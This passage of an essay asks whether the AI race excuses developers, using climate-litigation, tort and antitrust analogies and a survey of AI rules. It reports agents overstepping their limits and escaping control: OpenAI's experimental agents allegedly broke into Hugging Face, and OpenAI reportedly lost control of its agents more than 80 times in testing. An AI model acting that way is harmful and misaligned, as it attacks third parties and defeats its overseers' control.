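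Victims of an AI accident can also often find out whose system was involved, because developers keep records of what their models do. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Finding out will be harder when someone has altered a freely downloadable model, or when agents from several companies have interacted. In those cases, courts might do better to follow *Summers* and require each company to show that its own system was not to blame. That would give developers a good reason to keep complete records.

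A company may instead admit its part but argue that it was tiny. The Peruvian farmer Saúl Luciano Lliuya sued the German energy company RWE for about half a percent of the cost of protecting his town from a glacial lake, roughly RWE's share of the world's industrial emissions. He lost in 2025 because the judges put the risk of a flood reaching his house at only about 1%. But the court in Hamm fully accepted that such a company can be liable in proportion to its contribution, according to *De doorwerking van internationaal recht in klimaatzaken tegen bedrijven*, a Dutch article on climate cases against companies.

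### If Shell doesn't sell the oil

Energy companies have also made the replacement argument in court, where lawyers call it market substitution. In *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019), an Australian company argued that if it could not open a coal mine, steelmakers would buy their coal from another mine and the emissions would be the same. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, rejected the argument. Nobody could be certain that the other mine would open, and he did not think a hypothetical mine was a reason to approve a real one with unacceptable effects. He would have refused permission anyway because of the damage to the landscape and the community.

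Two years later, the environmental group Milieudefensie won a much broader ruling against Shell. The Hague District Court (2021) ordered the company to reduce its net emissions by 45% from 2019 levels by 2030, though Shell only had to make its best efforts to reduce emissions from the fuel it sold to customers. Shell had argued that its competitors would sell whatever it did not. The judges doubted that competitors would replace all of it. They also held that Shell's inability to solve the problem alone did not remove its "individual partial responsibility", and that preventing dangerous climate change mattered more than its commercial interests.

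Shell won its appeal in *Shell plc c Milieudefensie* (2024), but on narrower grounds than people sometimes suppose. The Hague Court of Appeal agreed that companies like Shell have their own duty to limit emissions, even where no regulation requires it. The court based this duty on how serious the danger was, how much such companies had contributed to it, and how much they could do about it. All three considerations apply at least as well to a leading AI developer that believes its own warnings.

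But the judges would not order a 45% cut. Shell was already planning large cuts in emissions from its own operations, and the judges found no agreed percentage for cutting the emissions of an individual oil company's customers. They also gave weight to substitution. Lexxion's *Climate Litigation Brief #4/2024* (2024) explains that Shell could have met the target by reselling less fuel from other producers, and that other traders would have taken over that business with no benefit to the climate.

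This reasoning is more convincing for reselling than for producing. If a trader stops reselling another company's oil, someone else can sell it. If a producer leaves oil in the ground, a rival has to extract more to replace it, which takes time and usually raises the price. The appeal judges thought Shell's plans for new oil and gas fields might conflict with its duty. In AI, a cloud company that stops reselling access to another developer's model is like the trader, because customers can get the same model elsewhere. A developer that decides not to train a new model is more like the producer, although a rival with a similar model almost ready could replace much of its work.

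The appeal ruling also separates the question of whether someone has a duty from the question of whether a particular order to carry it out would achieve anything. People who make the replacement argument tend to merge the two. A judge who expects an order to be useless has a good reason not to issue it, but the company still has to look for something useful to do.

The Dutch Supreme Court has not yet ruled on the case. At a hearing on 22 May 2026, Shell argued that lawmakers, not judges, should set limits on a company, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) expects a judgment in the second or third quarter of 2027. Milieudefensie has brought a second suit against Shell. Loyens & Loeff's *Background of the Shell litigation* describes it as part of a trend towards asking courts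 to require specific, preventive conduct from individual companies, which may avoid the difficulty of choosing a percentage for emissions cuts.

### Adding up small contributions

In *Godkjenning av planer for utbygging og drift av petroleumsforekomster kjent ugyldig* (November 2026), the Supreme Court of Norway considered how regulators should treat one contribution among many. The government had approved several North Sea oil and gas developments without assessing the emissions from burning what they produced. All eleven judges agreed that it should have assessed them, and six of the eleven held that it also had to consider each project together with the other existing and approved projects on the Norwegian shelf. The approvals were therefore invalid. The oil companies were not parties to the case and do not automatically lose their permits, but the ministry has to reconsider.

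The ruling concerns a government's procedure and finds no company at fault. Still, the majority's approach would correct the weakness in the marginal risk analysis that Anthropic's policy allows, because a regulator required to assess all developers together would consider their combined danger before approving the next model.

The International Court of Justice addressed the same problem among states in an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025. It held that a state can be responsible for failing in its own duty to protect the climate even though many others contributed to the damage, and that an injured state can bring a claim against each responsible state separately. A state breaches this duty by taking too little care, which can include failing to regulate private companies. To get compensation, the injured state must still show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and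 its losses.

The opinion is not binding, and governments are still working out its consequences. The Dutch government's *Reactie van het kabinet op het advies van het IGH inzake klimaatverandering* (2026), which explains to parliament what the opinion means for the Netherlands, appeared almost 16 months after the opinion. The opinion also rests on climate treaties and established environmental law, and states have no comparable treaty on frontier AI. Still, it would be odd for the American government to accept this reasoning about emissions and then treat China's AI programme as a complete answer to questions about its own.

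### Which AI rules are binding?

By December 2026, developers were subject to some binding rules, but much of what politicians had announced was voluntary or still a draft.

| Measure | What developers would have to do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report serious incidents | Binding |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the serious risks of their most capable general-purpose models | Binding |
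| California's suit against OpenAI | Change OpenAI's practices and give up some profits | No judgment yet |
| White House accord | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors | Voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | Accept government evaluators and liability for unintended harm | Discussion draft |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It also protects employees who report dangers. The law makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding, but the company mostly decides what to promise. A framework that lets a developer relax its precautions when rivals are careless can therefore satisfy the law without reducing the pressure to race.

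The EU goes further by requiring companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models there, wherever they are based, to evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce any systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to extend strict product liability to software. A person injured by a defective AI system can then claim compensation without proving carelessness, so a developer may have to pay even if it deserves no blame.

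The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord is voluntary, so a company that falls behind its rivals still has the same reason to drop its commitments. But a company that breaks its public safety promises may face a claim that it deceived people.

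*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would do the most of the three to make developers pay for harm. It would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, place government evaluators inside the companies, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Only one Republican supports the draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

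### California against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. Bonta alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, and that the company learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it. He also writes that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

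Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew that the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He attributes the attack to a culture that puts growth and rapid development before safety. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. If they are true, competition may explain the culture, but it would not make the attack less foreseeable. Bonta also argues that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from a company's unsafe experiments, which is close to Joseph Heath's view of what competition permits.

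In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since the attack.

One could read the remark about other labs as "everyone does it". Hand would ask whether OpenAI left out an affordable precaution, such as better isolation of its test environment or closer monitoring, whatever its rivals were doing. But the remark may also mean that nobody yet knows how to make such agents reliably obey. That would be a better defence of the agents' behaviour than of the decision to run hundreds of them where they could reach the internet.

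It may also be unfair to sue only one company if others have been equally careless. A driver stopped for speeding can complain that the police let ten other cars go by, but he was still speeding. His complaint is about how the police choose whom to stop, and the remedy is to stop the others too.

### Can rivals lawfully agree to slow down?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or cut output, whatever their benefits. They judge most others by their effect on competition. Successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, which gives companies a strong reason to be cautious.

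A pact among developers to train models more slowly looks a lot like an agreement to cut output. The developers would say that it protects the public, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price because it feared that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The justices refused to accept a defence based on the assumption "that competition itself is unreasonable", and left it to Congress to change the law if competition was bad for safety.

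Antitrust law is strict about agreements between competitors for good reasons. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Companies that agree to slow down a technology may slow down the part that protects people. A pact between AI developers could also help them keep out a smaller rival with a safer product.

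So antitrust law gives some support to developers' claim that they cannot coordinate. A company can reasonably refuse to sign a private agreement on the pace of training without legal protection, especially since four consumers have already sued over an alleged one. Even separate announcements carry some risk. Each developer can legally watch its rivals and independently decide to match them, but a plaintiff could argue that one company's public proposal and another's public welcome amount to an agreement.

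Companies still have several lawful ways to coordinate. American courts generally protect competitors who jointly lobby for a law, even one that would restrict competition between them. Developers can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a planned agreement. They can also share research on how to test or monitor models, which courts treat more leniently than an agreement to limit output. The Sherman Act also doesn't prevent Congress from setting the pace of development for all companies, or governments from negotiating a treaty.

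The race is therefore a better excuse for a developer that has tried these routes. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver and for binding legislation, so he can fairly say that a private agreement is not yet available to him.

### When the rules bind everyone

Rules that bind every competitor remove the pressure to keep up by taking risks, so that pressure is no longer an excuse. Suppose the city puts a camera at every traffic light and fines every courier who runs a red light. Rosa can now stop without losing jobs to Ravi, because he has to stop too. If she still runs red lights, she can no longer say she was only trying to keep up.

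But the penalty has to be large enough. In the LessWrong model with a 5% danger, a developer gains 0.50 by racing against a cautious rival and avoids a loss of 0.95 by racing against a rival that also races. If punishment were certain, a fine between 0.50 and 0.95 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each developer would hold back only if it trusted the other to do so. A fine above 0.95 would make holding back the better choice whatever the other did. If regulators caught only half of all violations, the fine would have to exceed 1.90 to have that effect, nearly twice the value of winning the race.

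A penalty of $1 million per violation is far too small to deter a company with billions in revenue. A company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay a very large fine, and in the worst case nobody would survive to collect it. For the gravest risks, a regulator who can stop a training run or block a release is likely to relieve competitive pressure better than a court that awards damages afterwards.

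Rules also relieve only the pressure from the companies they bind. An American limit would stop OpenAI, Google and Anthropic from using one another as a reason to hurry, but would not bind a Chinese developer. The EU can set conditions for models that foreign companies sell in Europe, but has much less influence over a secret government project elsewhere. An American developer could still cite these foreign rivals to ask for a looser limit, but could not use them to excuse breaking the limit while its domestic rivals obeyed.

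Obeying a weak rule does not make a developer blameless either. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety regulation as evidence of reasonable care, not as proof of it, for much the same reason Hand gave about custom. If the city requires couriers to stop only at lights near schools, Rosa may avoid a fine for riding into a crowd elsewhere, but the people she hits can still blame her.
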